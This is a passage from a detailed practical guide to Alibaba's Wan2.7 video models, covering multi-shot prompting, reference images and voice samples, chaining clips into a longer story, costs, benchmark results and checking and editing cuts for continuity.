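- The last three sentences limit the sound. The prompt guide warns, for reference-to-video, that the model makes up dialogue and music when the prompt mentions none. Wan2.7's text-to-video model also adds sound by default, so the same precaution is sensible here.

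For a first round, the user could try four seeds at 720p, with the length set to 15 seconds and rewriting turned off. The same four attempts at 1080p would cost about $9. All four should use the same model version, because Alibaba offers dated versions as well as plain wan2.7-t2v.

The prompt can make the coat more likely to match across the cuts, but it doesn't determine exactly what the face looks like. Reference pictures can help with that.

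### The same scene in seven shots

A more restless director might cut the story like this:

| Seconds | Shot |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The woman hurries along the street in the rain |
| 2–4 | Her hand pushes the café door |
| 4–6 | She steps inside |
| 6–8 | The man looks up, and she says "Good afternoon" |
| 8–10 | She walks towards the window |
| 10–12 | She sits down |
| 12–15 | In close-up, she orders the coffee |

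The text would still fit within 5,000 characters, but there would not be enough time for all the action. The man has no time to nod after the greeting, and the order fills almost all of the last shot, so the clip ends on her final word. A cut that comes half a second late takes a quarter of a two-second shot, compared with a tenth of a five-second one.

The seven-shot version also has more to keep consistent, with six cuts instead of two and a street as well as a café. Three shots form three pairs that have to match, while seven form 21. Suppose each shot came out right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three would be right in 34% of attempts (0.7³) and all seven in 8% (0.7⁷), so getting every shot right would take about three attempts on average with three shots and twelve with seven. The 70% is invented, and faults within one clip are unlikely to be fully independent, but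 success gets rarer quickly as shots are added.

Short shots suit a montage without speech. Alibaba's detective example has no dialogue. Neither does its sample about a garden in a futuristic city, which starts with two shots of two seconds each. If the café scene needs seven shots, spreading them over two clips would be better.

### Failures and their signs

The quickest check is to count the cuts, because a clip with three shots has exactly two. If a requested cut is missing, one view continues past the end of its time range. It helps to check the clip's length before rewriting the prompt. If the clip runs five seconds instead of 15, the request left out the duration setting. If only the last shots are missing, the prompt may have been too long. Otherwise, the obvious change is to add an explicit "hard cut" at the start of the missing shot.

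Merged shots are harder to spot, because everything in the script may still happen. The camera may glide from the table to the woman's face instead of cutting, or she may walk from the door to her chair in a single shot. The prompt's wording often makes this more likely. The first example in Alibaba's text-to-video guide, about a cheetah hunting an antelope, numbers five shots but describes a camera that descends, keeps moving right, slows down and zooms in. A single take could satisfy nearly all of it. Neighbouring shots need different sizes or angles, and the second shouldn't begin with a movement that continues the first.

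An event can also appear in the wrong shot. The woman might already be sitting down before the first cut, or order her coffee during the medium shot. Zhu and colleagues list this among the errors a rewriter can introduce, along with omitting a requirement, altering it or contradicting it later in the plan. If rewriting was on, the user should turn it off and try the same seed again. If the fault remains, the shot probably contains too many events, and moving one to another shot will help more than adding adjectives.

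It is easy to write too much dialogue for a shot, which leads to hurried speech, a missing last word, or a voice that continues after the cut, when the speaker's mouth is out of view. One WanPE test request, as printed in English, has 19 words of dialogue in five seconds, including a line that a tearful woman must say in a choked voice. At an ordinary pace, the dialogue alone would take more than seven seconds.

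The simplest remedy is to shorten the line. A user who cannot do that can record it and supply the audio file, and the model will match the mouth movements to it. For the café, the file would be 15 seconds long, with the greeting at about three seconds and the order at about ten. The recording sets when the words are spoken, but the prompt still has to make clear who speaks them.

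## Fixing characters, voices and settings with reference inputs

With reference-to-video, the woman's face comes from a picture instead of being left to chance. The user supplies pictures, videos or recordings and uses the prompt to assign each one a part in the scene.

### The procedure

1. **Choose the references.** Each one can show a person, an animal, an object or a place. According to Alibaba Cloud's *万相2.7-参考生视频API参考*, the Chinese manual for programmers, a reference for a character must contain only that character. A photograph of the woman and the man together is therefore unsuitable for either of them.

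2. **Put them in order.** The order of the files in the request determines their labels. The first image is "Image 1" and the first video is "Video 1", because the service counts images and videos separately.

3. **Attach the voices.** Each voice sample belongs to one image or video. The model copies only its timbre, the quality that makes one speaker sound different from another, and ignores the words. A reference video with sound supplies its own voice unless the user attaches a separate sample, which then takes priority. Alibaba Cloud recommends a sample in the same language as the prompt.

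4. **Name the references in the prompt.** Both "Image 1 sits in Image 2" and "the woman from Image 1 sits in the café from Image 2" are acceptable. The longer form is safer, because a wrong label is easier to notice when a description stands next to it.

5. **Add a first frame if the opening picture matters.** If the woman is already in that frame, a separate portrait can reinforce her face and carry her voice. If she enters later, the portrait determines how she looks when she arrives. The first frame has no number, and the prompt doesn't need to mention it.

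6. **Generate.** The sample requests in Alibaba Cloud's *Reference-to-video*, the user guide, turn prompt rewriting off, which is sensible for a prompt full of labels. Waiting times vary: two sample responses in the manual show ten-second clips that took about 7 and 17 minutes.

The manual sets these limits:

| Input or output | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reference images and videos | At least one and at most five, combined |
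| First frame | At most one, in addition to the five |
| Reference image | 240 to 8,000 pixels per side, up to 20 MB, no transparency |
| Reference video | 1 to 30 seconds, up to 100 MB |
| Voice sample | 1 to 10 seconds, WAV or MP3, up to 15 MB |
| Finished clip | 2 to 15 seconds, or 2 to 10 if any reference is a video |

So at Alibaba, the ten-second maximum that Artlist lists for reference-to-video applies only when the references include a video. Resellers also differ on voice samples. Novita AI asks for 3 to 30 seconds, so a sample of 3 to 10 seconds meets both requirements.

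Reference images are free, but Alibaba Cloud charges for up to five seconds of reference video on top of the finished clip. A ten-second clip made with one long reference video costs as much as 15 seconds of output. With two reference videos, it charges for at most 2.5 seconds of each.

### How a wrong label swaps two characters

Some hosting sites number the references differently. Magnific's *Alibaba WAN 2.7 integration* and EvoLink's *Wan2.7 Reference Video* follow Alibaba's system, and Segmind's *Wan 2.7 Reference to Video* writes "Image1" without the space. Novita AI instead uses "character1", "character2" and so on, in a single count across images and videos. Suppose a user uploads a video of the man behind the counter, then a portrait of the woman:

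| Place in the list | File | Separate counts | Single count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Video of the man | Video 1 | character1 |
| 2 | Portrait of the woman | Image 1 | character2 |

On Alibaba's service, the prompt for a woman greeting a man would be "Image 1 comes in from the rain and greets Video 1." A user who moves to the other system might change this to "character1 comes in from the rain and greets character2", but character1 is the man there, so the roles are reversed. The correct prompt is "character2 comes in from the rain and greets character1."

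This mistake is easy to miss because each voice stays with its file. The man still has the man's voice, so the clip looks and sounds normal until someone compares it with the script. If the faces are in the right places but the voices are not, the user has probably attached the voice samples to the wrong files.

Atlas Cloud's *Wan 2.7 Reference-to-Video* also uses "character1" and "character2" but takes images and videos in separate fields. Before paying for a full scene on an unfamiliar site, a user can test the labels with a two-second 720p clip in which character1 raises a hand and character2 stands still.

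Alibaba's own guide numbers the reference images differently in a displayed prompt and in the code below it. In the displayed prompt, a man holds Image 2, evidently his instrument, and plays on the chair from Image 3. In the code, Image 2 is the bouquet that the woman carries, Image 3 is the instrument, and Image 4 is the chair. Anyone who pastes the displayed prompt into that code would therefore be using the bouquet as the man's instrument and the instrument as his chair.

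### Choosing the references

One clear portrait is usually the best start. It should show the character in costume, since the model may copy the clothes along with the face. Alibaba Cloud also allows more views of the same character, which give the model details that a frontal portrait lacks, such as the character's profile or the back of a coat. But each extra file uses one of the five reference slots, and the model may treat the pictures as different people.

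Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRef-Compass*, call this failure identity splitting, in which several views of one character become several characters. Their example comes from SkyReels-V3, an open model, not from Wan2.7. For most test cases with people and other references, they joined several views into one picture when a model accepted only one image per person. A Wan2.7 user could do the same to use fewer reference slots, adding a sentence such as "Image 1 shows one woman from three angles". However, Wan2.7 also accepts storyboards in panels and could treat the combined picture as one. Extra views are worth trying only when the script shows the character from behind or in profile.

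A reference video shows a face from changing angles and can also supply the voice, but it reduces the maximum clip length from 15 seconds to 10 and adds to the price. A portrait with a voice sample has neither drawback, so it is the better choice unless the way a person moves is important.

A setting that recurs in the story, such as a café, should have its own reference, because otherwise the model generates a new version of it for each clip. The reference should be a still image, since Alibaba Cloud advises against reference videos that show only a setting. The setting can also be shown in a first frame, which leaves all five reference slots free for people and objects. However, a first frame also fixes the opening composition, and the clip takes approximately that frame's aspect ratio, even if the user has requested a different one.

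### Setting the order of shots with a multi-panel image

A multi-panel image is one picture divided into ordered panels, like a page of a comic. Wan2.7 can use it as a storyboard, taking the characters, camera positions and sequence of events from the panels. Alibaba Cloud recommends writing the prompt as a list of shots, but says the list only needs the key shots because the model fills in the rest. It also recommends using only one multi-panel image at a time.

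One sample in Alibaba Cloud's guide resembles the café scene. Its nine-panel storyboard shows a tired woman coming into a convenience store out of the rain, taking a hot drink and exchanging a smile with the clerk. The prompt describes all nine shots, asks for consistent scenes and forbids text in the picture. The code for another nine-panel sample sets the length to ten seconds, or just over a second per shot. At that pace, the clerk's one line, "You worked hard today, too," would take about two shots, so a storyboard for a scene with dialogue needs fewer panels.

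The panels give more control over composition than a written shot list. If the first and third panels both show the window on the left, the model doesn't have to work out the layout from words. But each face is small, so the model has less detail to copy than it would from a portrait. Voices are also harder to assign, because each voice sample belongs to one reference and there is no obvious way to attach two samples to a single image of two people. Both examples in the guide use the panels as the only reference. Separate portraits are safer for a conversation with two fixed voices.

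### Making the pictures with Wan2.7-Image

Users without photographs can make the references with Wan2.7-Image. According to *Wan-Image*, the model accepts up to nine input images, offers detailed control over facial features, and has a prompt rewriter that treats multi-panel storyboards as a separate category. A user could generate one portrait of the woman, then submit it and ask for a side view, a back view and a picture of her at the counter. For series based on an existing picture, the rewriter describes separately what should stay the same and what should change.

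About a fifth of Wan2.7-Image's picture series failed in Alibaba's own evaluation, so the user should compare the pictures before making any video. If a character's collar differs between two views, for example, the video model receives contradictory instructions. Wan2.7-Image can also make pictures with transparent backgrounds, which reference-to-video doesn't accept. A plain grey background avoids this problem.

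Other image generators work too. The file names of Alibaba's sample storyboards begin with "banana_storyboard", so the storyboards may have come from Google's image model Nano Banana.

### A conversation in two shots

In this example, the woman asks the man for a table and he answers. It needs three references and no video, so the clip could last up to 15 seconds, though ten are enough.

| Label | Picture | Voice sample |
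|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | The woman in her red coat, from the front | Eight seconds of a warm, low female voice in English |
| Image 2 | The man in his green apron, from the front | Eight seconds of a rough, older male voice in English |
| Image 3 | The empty café, with the counter and window visible | None |

The prompt could read:

> Generate a multi-shot video of two shots joined by a hard cut. The scene is the café from Image 3 on a rainy afternoon, in soft grey light.
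>
> Shot 1 [0–5 s] Medium shot from the side, fixed camera. The woman from Image 1 stands on the left of the counter. Her hair is damp. The man from Image 2 stands behind the counter on the right. The woman asks: "Is the table by the window free?" The man listens with his mouth closed.
>
> Shot 2 [5–10 s] Hard cut to a closer shot over the woman's shoulder, fixed camera. The damp hair and red collar of the woman from Image 1 are visible at the left edge. The man from Image 2 faces her on the right and answers: "It is. I'll bring you a coffee." The woman stays silent.
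>
> Rain and quiet café sounds play throughout. There is no background music, no other dialogue and no text on screen.

The user requests the cut in the prompt's wording, as in text-to-video. RunComfy's *Wan 2.7 Reference to Video* mentions a multi_shots switch, but Alibaba's settings for this model don't include one. Each line has seven words and takes about three seconds to say, which leaves time for a pause before the cut. The second shot includes the woman's shoulder as well as the man so that viewers can check whether both characters stay consistent across the cut, including the woman's coat.

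The user can then check the result against the inputs:

- There are exactly two people. A third may be a split identity or an invented customer.
- The woman is the customer and the man is behind the counter. If they have changed places, the order of the files is the first thing to check.
- Each line is in the right voice. Listening without the picture, right after playing the two samples, makes a swap easier to hear.
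- The words are complete and nobody adds any. The woman's mouth is out of view in the second shot, so an extra line from her would be audible but not visible.
- Her collar and damp hair match the first shot, and the tiles and counter match Image 3.
- She stays on the left and he stays on the right.

If a check fails with one seed, another seed may fix it. If it fails with every seed, removing a reference can help find the cause. For example, if the woman's face improves without the café picture, a first frame can show the café instead.

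### What is hard about references

*OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark of what video models take from a reference. Its results show which kinds of reference are difficult for models of Wan2.7's type, but they don't measure how good Wan2.7 is, because it was not among the 11 models tested.

The benchmark has 813 cases in seven task families. Five each use one kind of reference: content (the look of people, objects and places), motion, style, structure or narrative. The other two combine several references. Each case has its own checklist of about 15 items, for a total of 12,172. The instructions omit what the references show so that a model can't get a good result from the words alone.

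An AI judge scored how faithfully the models kept what they were meant to take from the reference, and whether they carried out the rest of the instruction. Automatic tools scored video quality. The family scores below are the average of all three, out of 100:

| Model | Content | Motion | Structure | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini Omni | 75.0 | 62.3 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
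| Kling 3.0 Omni | 76.0 | 64.2 | 71.1 | 68.6 |
| Vidu-Q2-Pro | 71.9 | 47.7 | 51.8 | 50.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models preserve the look of a reference better than its motion, structure or story. This conclusion rests on the fidelity scores alone. The pattern is less clear in the combined scores, where Gemini Omni does slightly better on narrative than on content. Motion is the clearest weakness, which is another reason to use a portrait rather than a video as the reference when only the face matters.

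The narrative family includes 45 storyboards of four to nine panels, 50 videos whose plot the model had to follow, and 25 cases that continue from a previous shot. These tasks made it harder for models to follow the rest of the instruction. Seedance 2.5's score for following it was 96.7 with content references but 72.7 with narrative ones, and Kling 3.0 Omni's fell from 94.2 to 65.9. The checklist also covers panel borders, numbers and draft lines that leak into the finished video. It therefore makes sense, when using Wan2.7, to describe the key shots in words as well as in panels, and to list "panel borders, numbers, captions" in the negative prompt, a separate field for unwanted content.

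The leading systems had less trouble matching each reference to its role. In tasks with several content references, all six closed models scored between 91 and 96 for using the right features on the right target. Four of the five open models scored below 66.

### How Wan2.7 did with three references

Zhang and colleagues tested Wan2.7. Their main benchmark has 300 cases, each with three reference inputs, and 30% of its prompts are for multi-shot videos. Some of the researchers work on Kling, a competing model, though Seedance 2.0 ranked first overall.

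Their similarity score starts with an automatic comparison between the references and sampled frames of the clip, then applies two penalties:

similarity = average match × (0.7 + 0.3 × stability) × naturalness

Stability and naturalness run from 0 to 1. Stability falls if the likeness fades or fluctuates during the clip, and naturalness falls if the character looks like a pasted cut-out. An average match of 0.70 with a stability of 0.8 and a naturalness of 0.9 gives 0.70 × 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.59. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most of the other measures from 1 to 5. Two of the eight models produced no sound, which is why some of the ranks are out of six:

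| Measure | Wan2.7 | Best score | Wan2.7's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the references | 0.566 | 0.616 | 7th of 8 |
| Fine details preserved | 4.80 | 4.85 | 4th of 8 |
| Right clothes, objects and actions for each character | 4.51 | 4.64 | 5th of 8 |
| Speech comes from the right character | 4.87 | 4.94 | 4th of 6 |
| Spoken words are correct | 4.41 | 4.86 | 5th of 6 |
| Events in the requested order | 4.76 | 4.76 | 1st of 8 |

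Wan2.7 usually gave each character the right part, but its likenesses were weaker than those of most rivals. It ranked first for event order, which is promising for scripts with several shots. However, its lead over Gemini Omni was only 0.013, and the average for this measure varied by about 0.03 when the researchers repeated the scoring on 60 cases. Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni also completed fewer cases because of their safety filters, so small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

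Speech was less reliable. Wan2.7 got the requested words right in 82.6% of English items and 84.0% of Chinese ones, while the six models with sound averaged about 88% in each language. Its typical errors were missing speech, irrelevant lines and dialogue spoken in English instead of Chinese.

These figures don't measure whether Wan2.7 reproduces a voice sample. Zhang and colleagues tested voice references only on Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, in 50 additional cases. The two scored 2.69 and 1.72 out of 5 for timbre, and neither copied voices reliably. Wan2.7 may do better or worse, so attaching a sample may not keep a voice the same in every clip.

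### The claim about five characters

Alibaba claims support for up to five distinct characters, the same number it offered weeks before Wan2.7 came out. An earlier edition of the user guide, Alibaba Cloud's *Reference-to-video* of 15 March 2026, offered scenes with "up to five characters". For the new model, Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-r2v* promises "superior stability for characters, props, and scenes" but gives no measurements.

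Five is also the maximum number of reference images and videos. A scene can therefore have five referenced characters, but they would fill all the slots. The café would have to come from the prompt or a first frame, and no character could have a second view in a separate file. None of the sample prompts in the current guide has more than two characters.

No published test appears to have given Wan2.7 five characters at once. Zhang and colleagues limited every model to three reference inputs, and their results suggest that likeness declines as scenes get more complex. Averaged over all the models, similarity for people was 0.693 when all the references showed one person, 0.552 when they mixed people, objects and places, and 0.541 when several characters or objects had separate roles. Similarity for objects and backgrounds stayed around 0.65 to 0.68. Part of the drop for people may come from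 the measurement, because faces in group scenes are often smaller, turned away or partly hidden.

The five-character claim is therefore credible as a description of what the service accepts, but not as a guarantee that the characters will stay consistent. Five people also form ten pairs that the model could confuse, compared with one in the café. A script with five speaking characters will probably work better if each clip shows only two or three of them.

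## Building, checking and repairing a story longer than one clip

A one-minute story needs at least four Wan2.7 clips, and the model can match the second clip to the first only by using what the user carries over from it.

### A minute in the café

The café scene extends easily. After the woman orders her coffee, the man brings it along with an envelope that somebody left for her. She opens the envelope, reads the letter and hurries out. The story can go through all four models:

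| Seconds | Events | Model | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | She comes in, greets the man, sits down and orders | Wan2.7-t2v | The three-shot prompt |
| 15–30 | The man brings the coffee and the envelope, and they talk | Wan2.7-r2v | Portraits, voice samples, a picture of the café and a new prompt |
| 30–45 | She opens the envelope and reads the letter | Wan2.7-i2v | The last frame of the second clip, a picture of the ending and a new prompt |
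| 45–60 | She stands up and hurries out while the man watches | Wan2.7-r2v | The same references as for the second clip and a new prompt |
| Any | Her coat has turned orange in one shot | Wan2.7-videoedit | The faulty shot and an instruction |

The first clip can supply some of the references for the second. A still from the close-up gives a portrait of the woman, and her order lasts about three seconds, which is long enough for a voice sample, although the recording will also include the rain. The man needs a new portrait and a voice sample from elsewhere, because his face is small in the wide shot and he only nods.

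It is safer to prepare the portraits and voice samples first and use reference-to-video for the opening as well. All the clips then take her face from the same source, and the user doesn't have to build the rest of the film around whichever woman the first prompt produced.

### Three ways to join clips

The first option is to continue an existing clip by giving Wan2.7-i2v a piece of video and a prompt for what happens next. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Wan image-to-video API reference* (2026), the input can last 2 to 10 seconds and the output up to 15. To continue a 15-second clip, the user therefore has to submit only its end. The output begins with the input, so a three-second input leaves room for up to 12 new seconds.

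A lead-in carries over movement as well as appearance. If the man's hand is halfway to the table, the model can work from its speed and direction. Nothing before the lead-in carries over, so if the woman has her back to the camera for those three seconds, the model has to generate her face from the prompt.

Wan2.7-i2v doesn't accept separate portraits to fill that gap. Alibaba Cloud's *Image-to-video 2.7* also doesn't permit an audio file alongside a lead-in, so a recording can't set her voice. The only extra file a user can add is a picture of the final frame. In its launch text, Alibaba Cloud says adding one gives smooth transitions and eliminates abrupt "braking", presumably meaning movement that stalls near the end of a clip, but it gives no measurements.

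The second option is to supply the first and last frames of each clip. A user can prepare pictures of the scene at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds and have the model generate the four clips between them. Alibaba Cloud recommends a first-and-last-frame model for long, coherent videos. The pictures carry faces, clothes, positions and light from one clip to the next. This mode does accept an audio file.

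But a still picture doesn't show movement, so a hand that was rising at the end of one clip may start to fall at the beginning of the next, even though the frames match. The background sound can also jump. Where two clips share a frame, deleting one copy avoids a tiny pause.

The third option is to reuse the same references for every new clip. The portraits, voice samples and picture of the café carry over the people's appearance, their voices and the look of the room, but not what has happened in the story. The portrait of the woman doesn't show that she has drunk half her coffee or opened the envelope, so the user has to include these details in each prompt.

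The choice between these methods should depend on the script. Continuation suits an action that runs through the join without a cut, such as the woman reaching for the envelope. At a hard cut, movement matters less, and reused references are usually better, with a first frame added if the opening positions matter. Putting the joins at hard cuts in the script makes the film easier to assemble.

### How errors build up

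No published test appears to have measured how quickly Wan2.7 drifts over a series of clips. As a simple model of that drift, suppose each new clip differs from its source, for example in the shade of a coat or the width of a face, by a random amount with standard deviation σ.

In a chain of continuations, each clip's source is the previous clip, so the last of n clips differs from the first by σ × √(n − 1). With reused references, every clip has the same source, so any two clips differ by σ × √2, however far apart they are.

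| Clips compared | Continuation | Same references |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1.0σ | 1.4σ |
| First and last in a one-minute story | 2.0σ | 1.4σ |
| First and last in a three-minute story | 3.7σ | 1.4σ |

The table assumes five clips for a minute of continuation and 15 for three minutes, because of the repeated lead-ins. It also assumes the same σ for both methods, which may be wrong, but it shows why a woman can look like a different person by the end of a chain even when every join looks fine.

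Errors that always go in the same direction are worse because they add up from one continuation to the next. If each continuation darkens the coat by 2%, it will be about 8% darker after four, but clips made from the references would each be 2% darker and still match one another.

Whether errors pass from one clip to the next depends on where the fixed frames come from. Making the frames separately from one set of portraits prevents this, though a face can still drift in the middle of a clip. Frames taken from finished clips form another chain, so errors can carry over again.

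Clips made from references or prepared frames are also easier to replace. If a user finds a fault in the second clip after finishing the fourth, they can remake only the second. In a chain of continuations, the third clip starts from the discarded footage, so the user probably has to remake every clip after the second as well. Continuations have to run one after another, whereas the other clips can run at the same time.

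### Is it a single pipeline?

Programmers use Wan2.7-Video as four models with separate names and different inputs, although Alibaba's launch text describes it as a "single cohesive system" for generation, editing, continuation and referencing. In early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-t2v* listed first and last frames, references and video extension as unsupported for the text-to-video model. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan 2.7 - Video Editing* directs anyone who wants to continue a clip to the image-to-video model.

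Some things do pass on automatically within a request. The rewritten prompt goes straight to the video model, picture and sound come out together, a continuation includes its lead-in, and an edit can keep the original sound. Between requests, the user has to do the following:

- Save each result within 24 hours, before Alibaba deletes it.
- Trim any 15-second clip before continuing or editing it, since both models accept at most ten seconds of video.
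- Extract the frames and portraits that the next model needs.
- Attach the references and voice samples again, in the right order.
- Describe the current state of the story in the new prompt.
- Join the finished clips in editing software and check that their dimensions match. In one of Alibaba's examples, a picture of 750 × 1,000 pixels leads to a video of 816 × 1,104, which is a slightly different shape.

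A developer can automate much of the file handling. Alibaba returns each result as a public web link, and the models accept public links as input, so a script could pass a short clip to the next model. For editing, Alibaba Cloud also accepts the ID of a stored file. Runware offers all the functions under one model name and can upload finished videos to the customer's storage.

The user still has to decide which frame, portrait or fact the next clip needs. "Single system" is a fair description of a family of models available from one account at one price per second, but it doesn't mean a user can put in a script and get back a continuous minute of film.

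### What a minute costs

Alibaba charges the same rate per second for all four models, but they count the seconds differently. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* gave these prices in late November 2026. The dollar prices come from Opper's *Wan 2.7 Image-to-Video*, a reseller's page:

| Provider | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second | 60 seconds at 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Beijing | ¥0.60 | ¥1.00 | ¥60 |
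| Alibaba, Singapore (international) | ¥0.73 | ¥1.10 | ¥66 |
| Opper | $0.10 | $0.15 | $9 |

Runware's sample response shows the same dollar rate at 1080p. Alibaba Cloud's website lists 1080p reference-to-video in Tokyo at about ¥0.14 a second, which is almost certainly a dollar price with the wrong currency label.

At $0.15 a second, generating four 15-second clips once costs $9. Some will be unusable. If, for illustration, 40% are good enough, each clip takes an average of 2.5 attempts (1 ÷ 0.4), and the expected total cost is $22.50.

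The joining method changes the bill:

| Method | Billed seconds per take | Cost per take | Expected cost if 40% are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clips from text, fixed frames or reference images | 60 | $9.00 | $22.50 |
| One clip and four continuations with three-second lead-ins | 72 | $10.80 | $27.00 |
| Six ten-second clips with a long reference video | 90 | $13.50 | $33.75 |

Continuation costs more because the user pays for the lead-in again each time. The last row includes the five extra seconds that a long reference video adds to each bill.

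These are averages. With a 40% success rate, there is about a 9% chance that getting four good clips will take more than 15 attempts, which would cost over $33.75. The calculation assumes that the user checks each clip and repeats only the bad ones. Someone who instead regenerated all four clips until every clip in a set was good would succeed with 2.6% of sets (0.4⁴) and spend about $352 on average.

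Wan2.7 is no longer the obvious choice on price. In late November, a temporary 30% discount cut the 1080p price of Alibaba's standard Wan3.0 model in Singapore to about ¥1.05 a second. That model can make clips of up to 30 seconds.

### Good-looking shots that don't fit together

How many clips are usable depends on how strictly someone checks the cuts. A face can look right in both shots even though a cup that was partly empty in the first is full in the second.

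*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for this. It contains 1,000 sequences averaging 5.3 shots each. The researchers took the sequences from existing footage instead of inventing prompts, because a written prompt rarely specifies where everybody is looking. They kept a sequence only if at least one person appeared in several shots.

The benchmark has 16 measures in four groups: picture quality and consistency, physical continuity, emotion, and film grammar. Small AI models do much of the scoring. The researchers trained them on the judgements of a much larger model and gave each one relevant evidence, such as measurements of facial muscle movements for the emotion scores. The four groups count equally towards the overall score, which runs from 0 to 1.

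Nine systems received a separate description for every shot. Wan2.7 was not among them. These four show the main finding most clearly:

| System | Picture quality | Object state | Coherence of facial action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance | 0.981 | 0.928 | 0.562 | 0.793 |
| HoloCine | 0.853 | 0.862 | 0.384 | 0.687 |
| LongLive | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| ShotStream | 0.994 | 0.573 | 0.387 | 0.601 |

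Good picture quality is weak evidence that a sequence is consistent from shot to shot. Of the nine systems, ShotStream had the best picture quality but the worst score for keeping objects in the right state. HoloCine scored much lower on picture quality but came second overall.

Seedance, the leading model, scored highest on both object state and facial action, which covers faces that freeze or change abruptly. Its score was far higher for object state, but each measure has its own scale, so it is safer to compare systems on the same measure. No system scored above 0.562 for facial action.

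To check the automatic scores, Wang and colleagues had ten experts rate 25 generated sequences, with four experts rating each one. When the experts preferred one sequence to another, the scores matched their preference in 75% of pairs for physical continuity, 73% for film grammar and 70% for emotion, but only 65% for facial action alone. The scores are useful for spotting patterns across hundreds of clips, but because they were checked against only 25 sequences, a careful viewing is a more reliable way to judge a single film.

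### How to check a cut

PersonaShot's categories make a good checklist. If each of the four clips has three shots, the film has 11 cuts, three of them at the joins between clips.

1. Before generating anything, write down what should be true at each cut. At 45 seconds, the envelope is open, the letter is in the woman's right hand, the cup is half empty and she is alarmed.
2. Watch the cut once at normal speed, with sound. This is the best test of emotion and rhythm, which are hard to judge from stills.
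3. Put the last frame before the cut next to the first frame after it. Compare the layout, objects, scale, screen direction and eyelines.
4. Watch two seconds on either side at half speed, looking only at the faces. An expression may jump at the cut or stay frozen through it.
5. Listen without the picture. None of PersonaShot's 16 measures covers sound, but a different voice or a sudden change in the rain gives away a join immediately.

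At the 45-second cut, the film goes from a close-up of the woman reading to a wide shot of her getting up. The man is at the counter, on the right of the picture:

| Category | What should match | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial layout | Her table is beside the window, across the room from the counter | The table is now next to the counter |
| Object state | The envelope is open and the cup is half empty | The envelope is sealed again |
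| Scale | The cup is the same size compared with her hand | The cup has become a bowl |
| Emotion | She is still alarmed | She is smiling |
| Screen direction | She is on the left and the man is on the right | They have changed sides |
| Eyelines | She looks right towards him, and he looks left towards her | Both look the same way |
| Rhythm | The shots get shorter as she hurries | She stands still for five seconds |

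Film-makers keep screen direction consistent by following the 180-degree rule. They imagine a line through the two characters and keep the camera on one side of it. If the camera crosses the line, the woman and the man swap sides on screen even though neither has moved.

Changes that the script explains, such as dry hair after a gap of half an hour, don't count as faults.

After checking the individual cuts, the user can find slow drift by putting one still from every shot in a row that starts with the woman's reference portrait. A coat can get slightly darker at each of 11 cuts without anyone noticing, but the first and last stills will look different side by side.

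### Editing or regenerating

Wan2.7-videoedit edits a clip of 2 to 10 seconds according to an instruction. Alibaba Cloud's sample prompts include removing a train, turning a cloudy day sunny, making a girl cry and changing the camera movement. Alibaba Cloud gives no success rate for such edits.

An edit makes sense when one thing is wrong and the timing is right. If the problem lies in the order of events or the positions of the people, a new generation is usually better:

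| Fault | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The coat is orange in one shot | Edit, with a picture of the red coat |
| There is an extra cup on the table | Edit |
| A character says the wrong word | Edit, if the new line fits the time |
| The woman sits down twice | Cut one of the shots, or regenerate |
| The characters have changed sides | Regenerate, with a first frame |
| Her face is wrong throughout the clip | Regenerate, with a better portrait |
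| A shot runs too long | Trim it in editing software |

When two shots don't quite match, the cheapest repair is sometimes to put another shot between them. A three-second shot of rain on the window, for example, costs $0.45.

Editing can cost more than starting again because Alibaba charges for both the input and the output. In the sample bill in Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference* (2026), an edit of about five seconds counts as ten. At $0.15 a second, editing a six-second shot costs $1.80 and editing ten seconds costs $3. Regenerating a 15-second clip costs $2.25, so one edit of more than 7.5 seconds costs more than one new attempt.

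If 40% of new clips are usable, a usable replacement costs $5.63 on average. The six-second edit is cheaper on average if it works at least 32% of the time, and the ten-second edit if it works at least 53% of the time. An edit is also more likely to preserve the good shots, since the user doesn't have to submit them.

To edit one shot of a longer clip, the user should:

1. Cut out the faulty shot at its existing cuts. A slight change in colour is less noticeable there than in the middle of a shot.
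2. Describe the change and what must stay, for example "Change the woman's coat to the red coat in the image. Keep everything else the same." The April reference allows up to three reference images, and Alibaba's later guide allows four.
3. Set audio_setting to "origin" if only the picture should change. The default setting lets the model regenerate the sound when the prompt describes any.
4. Leave the duration setting out. In this model, it only shortens the video.
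5. Turn prompt rewriting off, as for a finished shot list.

If the result needs another correction, it is better to edit the original again with both changes in one instruction. Editing the edited version risks accumulating errors, just as repeated continuation does.

### Checking that the rest stayed the same

Even with the instruction "Keep everything else the same," the model may still alter a face while it changes a coat. Most editing programs have a "difference" mode that can reveal this by subtracting one video from another. When the edited shot is laid over the original, unchanged areas appear black and the coat should light up. If the outline of the woman's eyes or the cup also lights up, it has changed or moved.

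Unchanged areas won't be perfectly black, because re-saving a video alters its pixels slightly. The user can measure this normal difference by exporting the original again and comparing the two copies. As an invented example, suppose the copies differ by an average of 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. If the edited shot differs from the original by 40 on the coat, 3 on the wall and 15 on the face, the edit has probably changed the face as well as the coat. How much difference is too much depends on the shot.

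This test works for an edit to a coat or a cup, but not for one that changes the light or the camera movement, because nearly every pixel should change. For those edits, the user has to compare stills from the beginning, middle and end of the shot, and repeat the checks for the cuts on both sides. An edited coat may match the picture of the coat and still be the wrong red for the neighbouring shots.

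If the camera doesn't move, the user can keep an unwanted change out of the film by laying the edited shot over the original in editing software and keeping only the coat from the edited version. Alibaba still offers an older editing model, wanx2.1-vace-plus, which can restrict a change to a marked area. It costs slightly more per second than Wan2.7-videoedit at 720p, but Alibaba charges only for its output.

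### Changing a line of dialogue

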